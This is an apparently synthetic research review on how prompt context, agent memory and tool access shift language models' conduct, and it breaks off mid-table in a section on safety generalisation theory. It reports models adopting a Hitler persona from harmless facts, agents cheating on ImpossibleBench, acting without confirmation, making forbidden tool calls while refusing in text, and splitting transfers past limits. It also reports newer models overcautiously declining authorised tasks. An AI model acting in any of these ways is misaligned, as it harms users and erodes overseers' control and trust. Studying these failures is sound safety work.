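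## Contexts that teach a character, a preference or a habit

When a model learns a new code or language, the main worry is that its values won't apply to what it has just learned. But a context can also change which values the model acts on, so that it learns new standards of conduct along with a new skill. Long runs of bad examples have this effect, and harmless material can too, including facts about someone's life and an AI agent's notes on jobs it has finished. The experiments on this all use ordinary language, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the failures.

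### A character inferred from harmless facts

In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions and first-person answers about Adolf Hitler, on subjects such as his favourite music, daily habits and place of birth. No single answer identified him, and none expressed a political or moral view. The researchers then asked the model five questions about who it was and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model scored the answers to the unrelated questions for alignment from 0 to 100.

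With about 6 facts in the prompt, Llama identified as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it almost always did. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53. Another part of the write-up gives a score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts, so the size of the fall is uncertain. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74, because the character made little difference to many of the added answers. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

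Berczi and colleagues explain this in Bayesian terms. The model could treat each fact as a separate rule for answering one question, or treat all the facts as coming from a single person. The second explanation accounts for all the facts, so it becomes more probable as they accumulate. It also implies answers to questions the facts don't cover, including moral ones.

This only works if the model already knows a character who fits the examples. Sets of examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, which earlier work had used for fine-tuning, had essentially no effect on the model's character when placed in a prompt, even with up to 90 examples. Facts about US presidents did have an effect, and with 32 of them, 40% to 60% of answers reflected the president or his era. GPT-4.1 had resisted the Hitler character better than Llama, yet it gave evil answers 44% of the time after one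 example based on the Terminator as a villain, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. So a model's resistance to one character doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. The need for a familiar character narrows the risk for newly learned skills, since a code book or software manual seldom resembles a set of facts about a person.

### Why the change is sudden

As the number of facts grows, the share of answers in character stays low at first, then rises steeply and levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. The belief-dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues accounts for this shape. In their formula, evidence adds to the log-odds of a character, and the same increase in log-odds changes the probability most near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%.

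Suppose the odds on a character start at 1 to 99, and every three facts multiply them by ten. The probability is then:

| Facts in the prompt | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the character | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Each group of three facts provides equal evidence, but the second and third groups each raise the probability by about 41 percentage points, while the first and last each raise it by about 8. In the full model, later examples count for less than earlier ones, so the upper part of the curve spans more examples.

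The model also predicts where the character becomes more likely than not. Without any steering of the model's activations, this happens when the number of examples reaches

*N*\* = (−*b*/*g*)<sup>1/(1−*d*)</sup>

where *b* is the log of the prior odds, *g* is the strength of the evidence, and *d* determines how quickly further examples lose weight. In the invented case *b* is −4.6, *g* is 0.77 and *d* is zero, which gives 6. If *d* were 0.5, halving the strength of the evidence would quadruple the number of examples needed.

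A safety test at a single prompt length could therefore be badly misleading. The invented model looks almost normal with three facts but has nearly always changed character with nine. Berczi and colleagues propose measuring, before a model's release, how many harmless examples it takes to bring out a harmful character.

Bigelow and colleagues also found S-shaped curves for harmless traits, such as an interest in music, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model's values are damaged. They found similar curves when a model had to learn a small new skill, using the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" with their meanings swapped. Their persona tests used yes-or-no questions on small models. The formula also fits the identity answers of a 70-billion-parameter model, which is useful further support. The alignment scores are a much looser measure of belief.

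Berczi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adds to the same sum:

log-odds = prior + shift from fine-tuning + shift from context

To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. In this test, training instilled the bad character and the context countered it, but more training should also make good values harder for context to override.

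### Different characters for different formats

A model can also keep two characters apart within one prompt. Berczi and colleagues mixed the Hitler facts with ordinary assistant answers and formatted the two sets differently. Llama took on the Hitler character when a question matched the format of those facts, and otherwise stayed closer to its usual behavior. Swapping the formats reversed the pattern.

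This may help explain why Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved much more in the letter code than in English after reading harmful examples written in the code. If the model forms separate beliefs about its character in each format, those examples would have taught it how to behave in the code but very little about how to behave in English.

It also makes it less informative to test whether a model still behaves well in English after learning a code. A model that has learned to be unscrupulous only in the code would pass that test, even though the context had changed its values. Researchers need to control the examples, as Li and colleagues did when they removed the harmful ones.

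### Acting a part

A model that answers as Hitler may have taken on new values, or it may be playing a role the prompt seems to request. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked inside the model for a difference between the two. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same kind of biographical facts for 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They trained a simple classifier, a truth probe, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, and applied it to false claims the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

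The facts changed what the model said but had little effect on how its activations represented such claims. Even fine-tuning on a character's answers moved the probe's score by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements typically score 0 and true ones 1. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly across many subjects, moved the scores of false claims related to historical evils by 0.28.

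So a character taught in the prompt seems to be mostly a performance, though Berczi and colleagues' early findings are mixed. In their work, the model sometimes detects that it is imitating someone and sometimes doesn't. Truth probes also measure factual belief, or perhaps only plausibility, rather than values, so a model could keep all its knowledge of physics and still act on a tyrant's priorities. A model that can send messages or delete files could do real harm while playing a part.

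### Guessing what a user values

People often teach a model their preferences by example, and the model has to work out what the examples have in common. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn the value behind a person's choices or a style that happens to accompany it.

Each prompt described 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user had made between two AI tools. For example, the user might always have chosen a formal tool that avoided harm over an informal one that promoted justice. Value and style went together every time, so either could explain the choices. In the final question, the researchers swapped the styles and asked the model to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoided harm or a formal one that promoted justice. They did no fine-tuning, so the model could learn the user's preference only from the prompt.

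Across nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. No model reached 50%, and the larger versions did slightly worse overall than the smaller ones. The rate varied by value, from well under 30% for keeping promises to 51% for respecting tradition.

The number of examples made almost no difference. This makes sense because the value and the style explained every example equally well, so further examples did not favour either one. In the Bayesian law, *p* and *q* were equal, so only the prior mattered. The benchmark therefore measures models' priors when the evidence is ambiguous, and those priors mostly favour style.

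Telling the models to look for the deeper value raised the figure to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on style. Reasoning can help when it makes the relevant feature explicit, as writing out a translation did in the letter code, but here it tended to reinforce the wrong feature.

The models did well when the researchers named the value, and human participants matched the named value to the right option 91% of the time. The models had more difficulty inferring the value from the choices. None of the human tests required that inference, so it is unclear how much better people would do. Predicting by style is also sometimes reasonable, since someone who has chosen a formal tool forty times may simply like formality.

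A low score is very weak evidence about a model's own trained values, because the models were predicting another person's choice and both options represented respectable values. A model could score zero and still refuse every harmful request. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may reveal biases that models acquired in training, which is plausible, but they tested neither safety training nor how models choose for themselves. Their result is more useful as a warning that users who teach a value only through examples can't count on the model to apply it when the style changes.

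### Lessons an agent saves from its work

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, often using other software. Some agents save lessons from each task and read the relevant ones before the next. This is still in-context learning, because the model reads the lessons as text in its prompt.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder 480B work through three rounds of software problems and summarise what it had learned. They then gave it requests for harmful code:

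| | No memory | With its lessons | With lessons labelled as reference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

With the lessons in its prompt, the agent neither refused nor succeeded on about a quarter of the requests, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm. Still, notes on routine programming produced a large change. The simple Bayesian law doesn't predict it, because such notes aren't evidence of an unscrupulous character, and harmless chat examples had no such effect on most of the models Dai and Patel tested.

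One possible reason is that the lessons are all about getting things done and never about declining. Another is that any long addition to the prompt might distract a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, separated the two. They let agents collect lessons from harmless tasks, then measured how many harmful web tasks they completed. As a control, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length:

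| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains very little of the rise. GPT-4o behaved unsafely more often when it read more lessons before each task. The researchers examined cases that had gone from safe to unsafe and attributed most to lessons that encouraged the agent to carry on with a task. In household tasks, though, 38.9% of Claude's new failures came from lessons that only fixed its output format. Before those lessons, the agent had seemed safer because it couldn't complete the task.

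Saving refusals as well as successes largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour. But it also made GPT-4o less successful at ordinary tasks, apparently because it refused too readily. The agent seems to learn a general tendency to act or to decline, without learning well enough when each is appropriate.

Later studies agree that memory can make agents behave less safely, but not that it always does. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents with memory committed more safety violations than an agent without it on the same stream of ordinary emails. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mixed harmful tasks with ordinary ones and found that saving skills improved performance on the ordinary tasks in 15 of 21 set-ups and increased harm on the harmful tasks in 17.

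Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *TAME*. They tested GPT-5.2 for safety, privacy, truthfulness and similar qualities as it gained experience of harmless tasks. With one memory system, its score on these qualities fell from 75.8% to 58.1% in tool use but hardly changed in programming. With another, it rose from 71.4% to 78.2% in science. So the effect of memory depends heavily on the kind of work and on how the agent stores what it learns.

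### Displaced values and wrong guesses

If a model fails because it has misjudged what someone wants, stating the person's wishes should fix the problem. This worked in the Deep Value Benchmark, where models did well once they were told which value mattered. Their failures came from wrong inferences about what the person wanted, and no trained value was overridden.

The drop in refusals among coding agents is different because the user's wishes were clear, and the same model had refused nearly all the same requests without its lessons. This is the best evidence here that harmless context can displace a trained value. Labelling the lessons as reference material brought back some of the lost refusals, so the value was still present in some form.

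The Hitler experiment also shows displacement, but in a more limited sense. The model's answers to moral questions changed greatly, in a direction that safety training discourages. However, the questions called for opinions and plans, which a model playing a part would naturally give in character. Helping with harmful requests would be stronger evidence that the character had displaced the model's values, but Berczi and colleagues didn't test whether the model would do so.

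Memory can teach a model the wrong lesson about what people want, which the model then follows in cases where it would otherwise have shown ordinary care. Shao and colleagues found this using 40 cases they wrote, in which an agent's records linked some action with success. In one, a medical agent's records linked reassurance with success, and it suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Across seven leading models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8%, compared with zero when the models had no memory. Telling the models to treat the records only as reference cut the rate to 51.4%.

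One incident may be enough to teach a model a habit. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, an agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its behavior then got much worse, because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings. The simulation covered a single scenario with only ten test questions at each stage, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

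*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a similar loss of context in tests mostly on Anthropic's models. After a user had asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agent later acted without asking for confirmation in high-stakes tasks that the permission was not meant to cover. More capable models were not safer. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, the stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more when they had memory.

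## Tools described to the model at run time

An agent also learns from its prompt which tools it can use. For each tool, the developer supplies a name, a description of what it does, and a list of arguments, the details the model has to fill in. A hospital might offer a tool named "retrieve_patient_record" with two arguments, the patient's ID and whether to include protected health information. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured output containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. Software outside the model carries out the call and usually adds the result to the context.

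A model can use a completely new tool without further training. The calling format isn't new, because developers train models to write tool calls. Much of the decision to call a tool also seems to carry over from one tool to the next. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found an internal signal for making a call that worked across tools, subjects and ways of phrasing a request. The model therefore has fairly little left to learn in context: what the tool does and how to fill in its arguments.

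The model has to work out from the same few lines whether a call would be acceptable. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, point out that standard tool descriptions have no separate field for safety information, such as whether an action can be undone or who must authorise it. Their study and two others from 2026 found that models often use tools to attempt actions they would decline in conversation.

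### Refused in chat, attempted with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: a chat without tools, a version with five tools available, and a more pressing version with the same tools. They used twenty fixed rules to check the tool calls for violations, such as asking for protected data or leaving out a required approval, and an AI judge to decide whether each chat answer was a refusal.

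The last two columns of the table cover only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. They show how often the same request led to an unsafe call once the model had tools:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, ordinary version | Unsafe call, pressing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
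| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Counting only refused requests is a good choice because a model can't change its score just by refusing more or less in chat. The rules wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. Command R's low rates are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The tool versions also differed from the chat version in wording because they mentioned specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the phrasing rather than the tools themselves. Most of the gap already appeared in the ordinary version, so pressure accounted for the smaller part. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, narrowed the gap from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

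### Refusing and acting in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira looked for cases in which a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. They tested six leading models of early 2026 in 17,420 runs, using simulated tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and employment. About a fifth of the runs were legitimate requests, included to check the scoring. Most of the other scenarios used known jailbreak techniques, so the failure rates are probably much higher than in everyday use.

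Fixed rules again decided whether a call was forbidden, and the researchers counted attempts even when a filter blocked them. The table shows the share of runs with no forbidden call under three system prompts:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
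| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude did so well mainly because it used no tools in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. When they did use tools, all six models made a forbidden call 76% to 89% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore don't credit Claude with better judgement. That seems a little harsh, since making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request. Tool avoidance explains DeepSeek's odd result better. DeepSeek made fewer calls of every kind when the prompt encouraged it to use tools.

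Even under the prompt stressing safety, there were 219 runs, about 5% of the total, in which the model refused in its text but had made a forbidden call. All six models did this at least occasionally. Under the prompt encouraging tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 text refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they sound. The researchers scored the model's final message, written after all its tool calls had finished, so a model could have looked up some data, realised that it shouldn't share it, and then refused. This can't explain the results of *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), which gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages. Of the calls the models made in response to harmful requests, 33.6% came with a refusal in the same turn, before the model had seen the page.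 But fetching a page is much milder than reading a patient's record, and may do no harm in itself.

### A spending limit

Respecting limits on authority is also a trained value, and Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested it in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same requests and rules with and without a transfer tool, for a total of 1,500 test cases. In some cases the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in others it let them through. A violation was any forbidden transfer, whether attempted or completed:

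| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B with tools | Mistral 7B with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Appealing to authority | 44% | 26% |
| Appealing to urgent need | 12% | 18% |

The violation rate without tools was zero only because a model without a transfer tool can't transfer money. It is fairer to compare what the models did with tools to the advice they gave in text. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, so its 63% violation rate with tools on plain requests does differ from how it behaved in text. Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 2% to 18% of cases for three types of request, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models.

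Mistral's violation rate on plain requests was 0%, so having a tool isn't always enough to cause violations. The highest rates are hard to interpret as failures of values. A model might break the limit on an ambiguous request because it treats the request as outside the limit, or on an arithmetic one because it gets the sum wrong.

Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking a model's actions hides how often it misbehaves. For the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted violations 82% of the time when the software blocked them, but completed violations 41% of the time when it didn't. The point is sound, but these numbers are poor evidence for it, because nothing blocked the transfers when the 41% was measured. Cartagena and Teixeira provide better evidence. Their filters reduced leaks of personal data from all six models under the neutral prompt, but had no detectable effect on how often the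 models attempted forbidden calls.

### The refusal signal during tool use

Gupta and colleagues also extracted an internal refusal signal from chat requests in each of their five models, much as Arditi and colleagues had. They measured it just before the model began its reply, when it was about to choose between text and a tool call. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available than in the chat version of the same request. Llama showed no clear change.

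A weaker signal predicted unsafe behaviour in all five models. When a run with an unsafe call was paired with a run without one, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its value in the chat version. This reversed 13% of unsafe calls for Llama, 20% for Mistral, 24% for Qwen and 34% for Command R. For Gemma it reversed 90%, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the reversed cases, each model made no tool call. When the models still made calls, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model makes a call, but has little effect on whether the call is safe.

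Refusal may still play more than a small part. Resetting one number is a very narrow intervention, and copying all of a request's activations, as Li and colleagues did with the letter code, had a much larger effect. The signal is also an imperfect measure of refusal in some of these models. Removing it in chat should make a model refuse less, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Llama's results are also uncertain because its rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main test but 61% in this experiment.

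Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse. They built a measure of harm from chat activations in eight open models and applied it to requests made with tools. It ranked a harmful request above a harmless one between 76% and 91% of the time, slightly less often than in chat. But with tools, a request had to score much higher on this measure than in chat before the models refused it. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

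Models lost more of this information about harm with the letter code than with tools. With tools, the request is still in plain English, and most of the change seems to happen after the model recognizes harm, when it uses that recognition to decide what to do.

### Why tools make a difference

One explanation is that developers train refusal mainly on text, so it doesn't fully govern tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the real details in its tool-call arguments. Rodríguez and colleagues found some support for separate processes inside seven of their models. The neurons that contributed most to recognising harm in chat were partly different from those that contributed most when tools were available, and switching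 off either set had the most effect in the setting where that set contributed most. But they could not tell whether safety training, tool training or pretraining caused this difference.

Refusals learned in text can carry over to tool calls, which contradicts the strongest form of this view, that text training never reaches them. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, and included no tool calls. Afterwards, the share of harmful requests on which the model called the tool fell by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 55 for Hermes 3 and 61.5 for Mistral Nemo. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four models, so their results are weak evidence about refusal. The researchers trained each model only once,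 but three large improvements are enough to show that the carryover can happen.

Another explanation is that the presence of a tool suggests to the model that using it is authorised. Rodríguez and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on this, adding the parts of a tool setting one at a time. These are the shares of harmful requests that four of their models refused:

| Model | Ordinary chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in English | Told to use the tools |
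|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference, but showing it the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the instructions asked for a reply in ordinary English. Showing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall in refusals. The comparison is imperfect because an AI judge scored the answers in the first two conditions, while in the others the researchers checked whether the model had called the relevant tool.

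The experiment shows that the tools matter, but not that models take them as a sign of permission. A list of tools may just trigger a habit of calling them. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* found that the tool set-up makes models tend to call a tool by default, and that the meaning of the request can then suppress this tendency. That would explain why a request has to be more harmful before models refuse it, even if they have no belief about permission. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) describes earlier work in which unnecessary tools made models worse at answering questions they could answer unaided, so the effect of tools isn't limited to safety.

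The best direct evidence for the authorisation explanation comes from Claude's written reasoning in Cartagena and Teixeira's study. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security. It then reasoned, "The tools have their own access controls built in", and requested four production passwords and keys. A filter blocked the calls in that run, but the same calls would have succeeded in the runs without a filter. A rough keyword search suggested that Claude recognised the risk in 87% of its unsafe runs.

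The prompt stressing safety told models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and it helped all six models. This would make sense if they otherwise treated access to a tool as permission to use it, though a general reminder to be careful might have worked just as well.

A third possibility is that the model doesn't foresee what its call will do. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, Gemma refused a request for a restricted legal file, offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool in a legitimate case, and said it would not actually carry out the call. But it wrote a valid call requesting privileged material, and real software would have run it.

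This can't be the main explanation for the other failures. Cartagena and Teixeira's tool descriptions explicitly stated that the tools gave access to sensitive data. In *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), models agreed more than 99% of the time that certain tools were unsafe, but still used them under pressure. The evidence best fits the view that models usually recognise the harm but have a higher threshold for refusing when tools are available. It is still unclear why the threshold rises.

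### Caution in newer models

By late 2026, some leading models were much more careful with tools. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, wrote matched versions of the same tasks using the same simulated tools. One version looked risky but was authorised, and another looked routine but required a forbidden action:

| Model | Avoided the forbidden action | Completed the authorised task |
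|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.2% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 97.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, uncensored version | 66.4% | 90.2% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 31% earlier in the year, because most of the scenarios in that study used jailbreak techniques. But they show that a high rate of forbidden calls is not inevitable when a model has tools. Most models now fail more often by declining work they have permission to do than by making forbidden calls.

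The uncensored version of Qwen completed far more of the authorised tasks than the standard version, so the standard version's failures were mostly due to caution rather than a lack of skill. The uncensored version also took the forbidden action about a third of the time, while the standard version almost never did. The modification therefore removed something that had restrained the model's actions as well as its words.

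Yang and colleagues conclude that current safety mechanisms work largely by making models more cautious in general. A cautious model may well be safe with an unfamiliar tool, but partly because it often won't use the tool at all. Training a model to respect specific permission limits would have to improve both columns of the table.

### When the tool is unfamiliar

No published study seems to vary how new a tool is to the model while keeping the request and the tool's function the same. The tools in these experiments sent money, searched files and looked up records, and most had names that described what they did, so only their details were new to the models. The results show that trained values can weaken when a model is given tools, but not whether they weaken further when it has to learn about a tool from its description alone.

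*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) comes close in method. It replaces the names of tools and arguments with less familiar ones and rewrites the descriptions, without changing what the tools do. But it measures whether models use the tools correctly, not safely.

PropensityBench comes closest in substance. Its agents could choose a safe tool or a dangerous one to complete a task, and were clearly warned about the dangerous one. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agents received increasingly urgent messages to finish the job. OpenAI's o4-mini used the dangerous tool in 15.8% of cases when its name sounded harmful. When Sehwag and colleagues changed only the name, to one that sounded harmless, the rate rose to 59.3%. The model evidently relied heavily on the name, even though its context contained everything it needed to judge the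 tool. The study didn't vary how familiar the tool was, only how dangerous its name sounded. The pressure on the agents also makes it hard to say how large the effect would be in ordinary use.

Some protection can carry over to tools outside the safety training. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up defences using only tasks that involved files, then tested them in eight other settings, including a database and a shopping site. Without defences, attacks succeeded between 41.0% and 63.4% of the time, depending on the model. One existing defence cut this to between 15.9% and 33.6%, and a new one kept the rate at or below 13.3% in every setting. However, the models' pretraining data probably included such software, so the tools were less unfamiliar to the models than the file-only setup suggests.

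The effect of an unfamiliar tool probably depends on whether the harm is apparent from the request or only from the tool's description. If someone asks in plain English for a colleague's private medical records, the model can recognise the harm from the request, whatever the tool is called. Nawal and colleagues found that the action a user asked for affected the decision to call a tool more than the topic did, which suggests that the meaning of a request still influences the model. But suppose a user asks an agent to free up some space, and the description of a tool called "tidy_folder" mentions that it also deletes other people's drafts. The model would have to learn of the harm from the description and give it enough weight to stop. The o4-mini result suggests that a harmless-sounding name could make that less likely.

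## Why safe conduct is harder to carry to new tasks than skill

An agent given an unfamiliar tool or task has to work out both how to do the job and how to do it safely. When it manages only the first, the cause may be poor safety training, which developers could improve. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the difficulty is inherent to safety, because the safe way to do a task changes more sharply from one task to the next than the way to do it without regard to safety. Training on some tasks therefore teaches an agent less about how to do the next one safely than about how to do it at all. If they are right, safe conduct would lag behind skill on new tasks even if the agent behaved perfectly on every training task.

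Suppose a drone has to fly to a point on the far side of a building. Moving the target a metre to the left hardly changes the direct route, which goes straight through the building. But it could make the left side the shorter way round, which would change the safe route completely. A student who had watched a few flights could guess the direct route to a new target fairly well, but might easily get the safe route wrong.

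### How sharply the right answer changes

The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this sharpness. It is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that produced it:

Lip(*f*) = max |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| / |*x* − *y*|, over all pairs of different inputs *x* and *y*

If the constant is 2, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. Here, the input is a description of the task and the output is the right way to act.

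Suppose a student has learned exactly what to do in one task and meets a new task at a distance of 0.1 from it. If the student repeats what it learned, its error is at most 0.1 when the constant is 1, but could reach 1 when the constant is 10. With a larger constant, training tasks must therefore lie closer together to keep the worst error down. Doubling the constant doubles the number of training tasks needed if tasks vary in only one respect, and multiplies it by about a thousand if they vary in ten.

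These are worst-case figures, and a function with a high Lipschitz constant can still be easy to learn. A straight line with a slope of 100 has a constant of 100, but a student who assumes it is a line needs only two points to learn it. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the constant as a stand-in for how hard it is to generalise, and rely on earlier research to connect the two. Guarantees based on Lipschitz constants also tend to be very conservative. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) used them to guarantee the safety of a controller that imitates a safe expert, but noted that the controller could stay safe in simulation with much smaller values than the guarantee required.

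### The control problem

Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a linear dynamical system, a standard model of something that a controller has to keep steady. At each step, a list of numbers *x*<sub>*t*</sub> describes how far the system is from where it should be. The agent chooses an action *u*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the next state is

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *Ax*<sub>*t*</sub> + *Bu*<sub>*t*</sub> + *Dw*<sub>*t*</sub>

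The matrix *A* determines how much of the current displacement carries over to the next step, and *B* determines what the action does. The term *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and *D* determines how it affects the system. Each step also has a cost:

*x*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>T</sup>*Qx*<sub>*t*</sub> + *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>T</sup>*Ru*<sub>*t*</sub>

*Q* sets the penalty for each kind of displacement, and *R* sets the penalty for acting. Only *Q* changes between tasks, so a new task is a new set of displacement penalties.

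The theorem concerns two teachers that choose actions by the rule *u*<sub>*t*</sub> = *K*(*Q*)*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, where the matrix *K*(*Q*) depends on the task. The plain teacher (the paper calls it "unsafe") minimises the expected cost when the disturbances are random and average to zero. The safe teacher minimises the cost under the worst possible series of disturbances with a limited total energy, which control theorists call *H*<sub>∞</sub> robustness. The theorem compares how sharply *K*<sub>safe</sub> and *K*<sub>plain</sub> change as *Q* changes.

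Safety in this problem means risk handling, the paper's term for coping with trouble when it comes. The paper also discusses risk avoidance, which means staying out of forbidden states, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on how much sharper the safe teacher's rule is:

Lip(*K*<sub>safe</sub>) ≥ α<sup>3</sup> / [‖*A*‖(2 + 4‖*B*‖<sup>2</sup>‖*R*<sup>−1</sup>‖)] × Lip(*K*<sub>plain</sub>)

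The norm ‖*A*‖ is the largest share of any displacement that can remain after one step if the agent does nothing. The alignment factor α lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when displacements fade most slowly in the direction where actions have the most effect and the smallest penalty.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Displacements fade quickly enough without any action. Rearranged, the condition is ‖*A*‖ < 1 / [1 + √2(1 + ‖*B*‖<sup>2</sup>‖*R*<sup>−1</sup>‖)].
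- *A*, *B* and *D* are symmetric, and they and *R* all commute, so the order in which one multiplies them makes no difference. This splits the problem into separate one-dimensional problems that the researchers can solve exactly.
- *A* and *D* are both non-zero in at least one of the directions that determine α.

If α, ‖*B*‖ and ‖*R*<sup>−1</sup>‖ are all 1, the coefficient in the theorem is 1/(6‖*A*‖), and the first assumption requires ‖*A*‖ to be below about 0.26. When ‖*A*‖ is 0.05, the safe rule's Lipschitz constant is at least 3.3 times the plain rule's. When ‖*A*‖ is 0.2, the coefficient is only 0.83, so safety could be slightly easier. The theorem guarantees that the safe rule has the larger constant only when ‖*A*‖ is below one-sixth, which means more than five-sixths of any displacement disappears in a single step without the agent's help.

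The true ratio is probably much higher than this limit. For a system with only one dimension, where *A* is a single number *a*, the paper's formulas give an exact ratio of 1 + 1/|*a*|:

| Share of a displacement that survives one step | Lower limit from the theorem | Exact ratio in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
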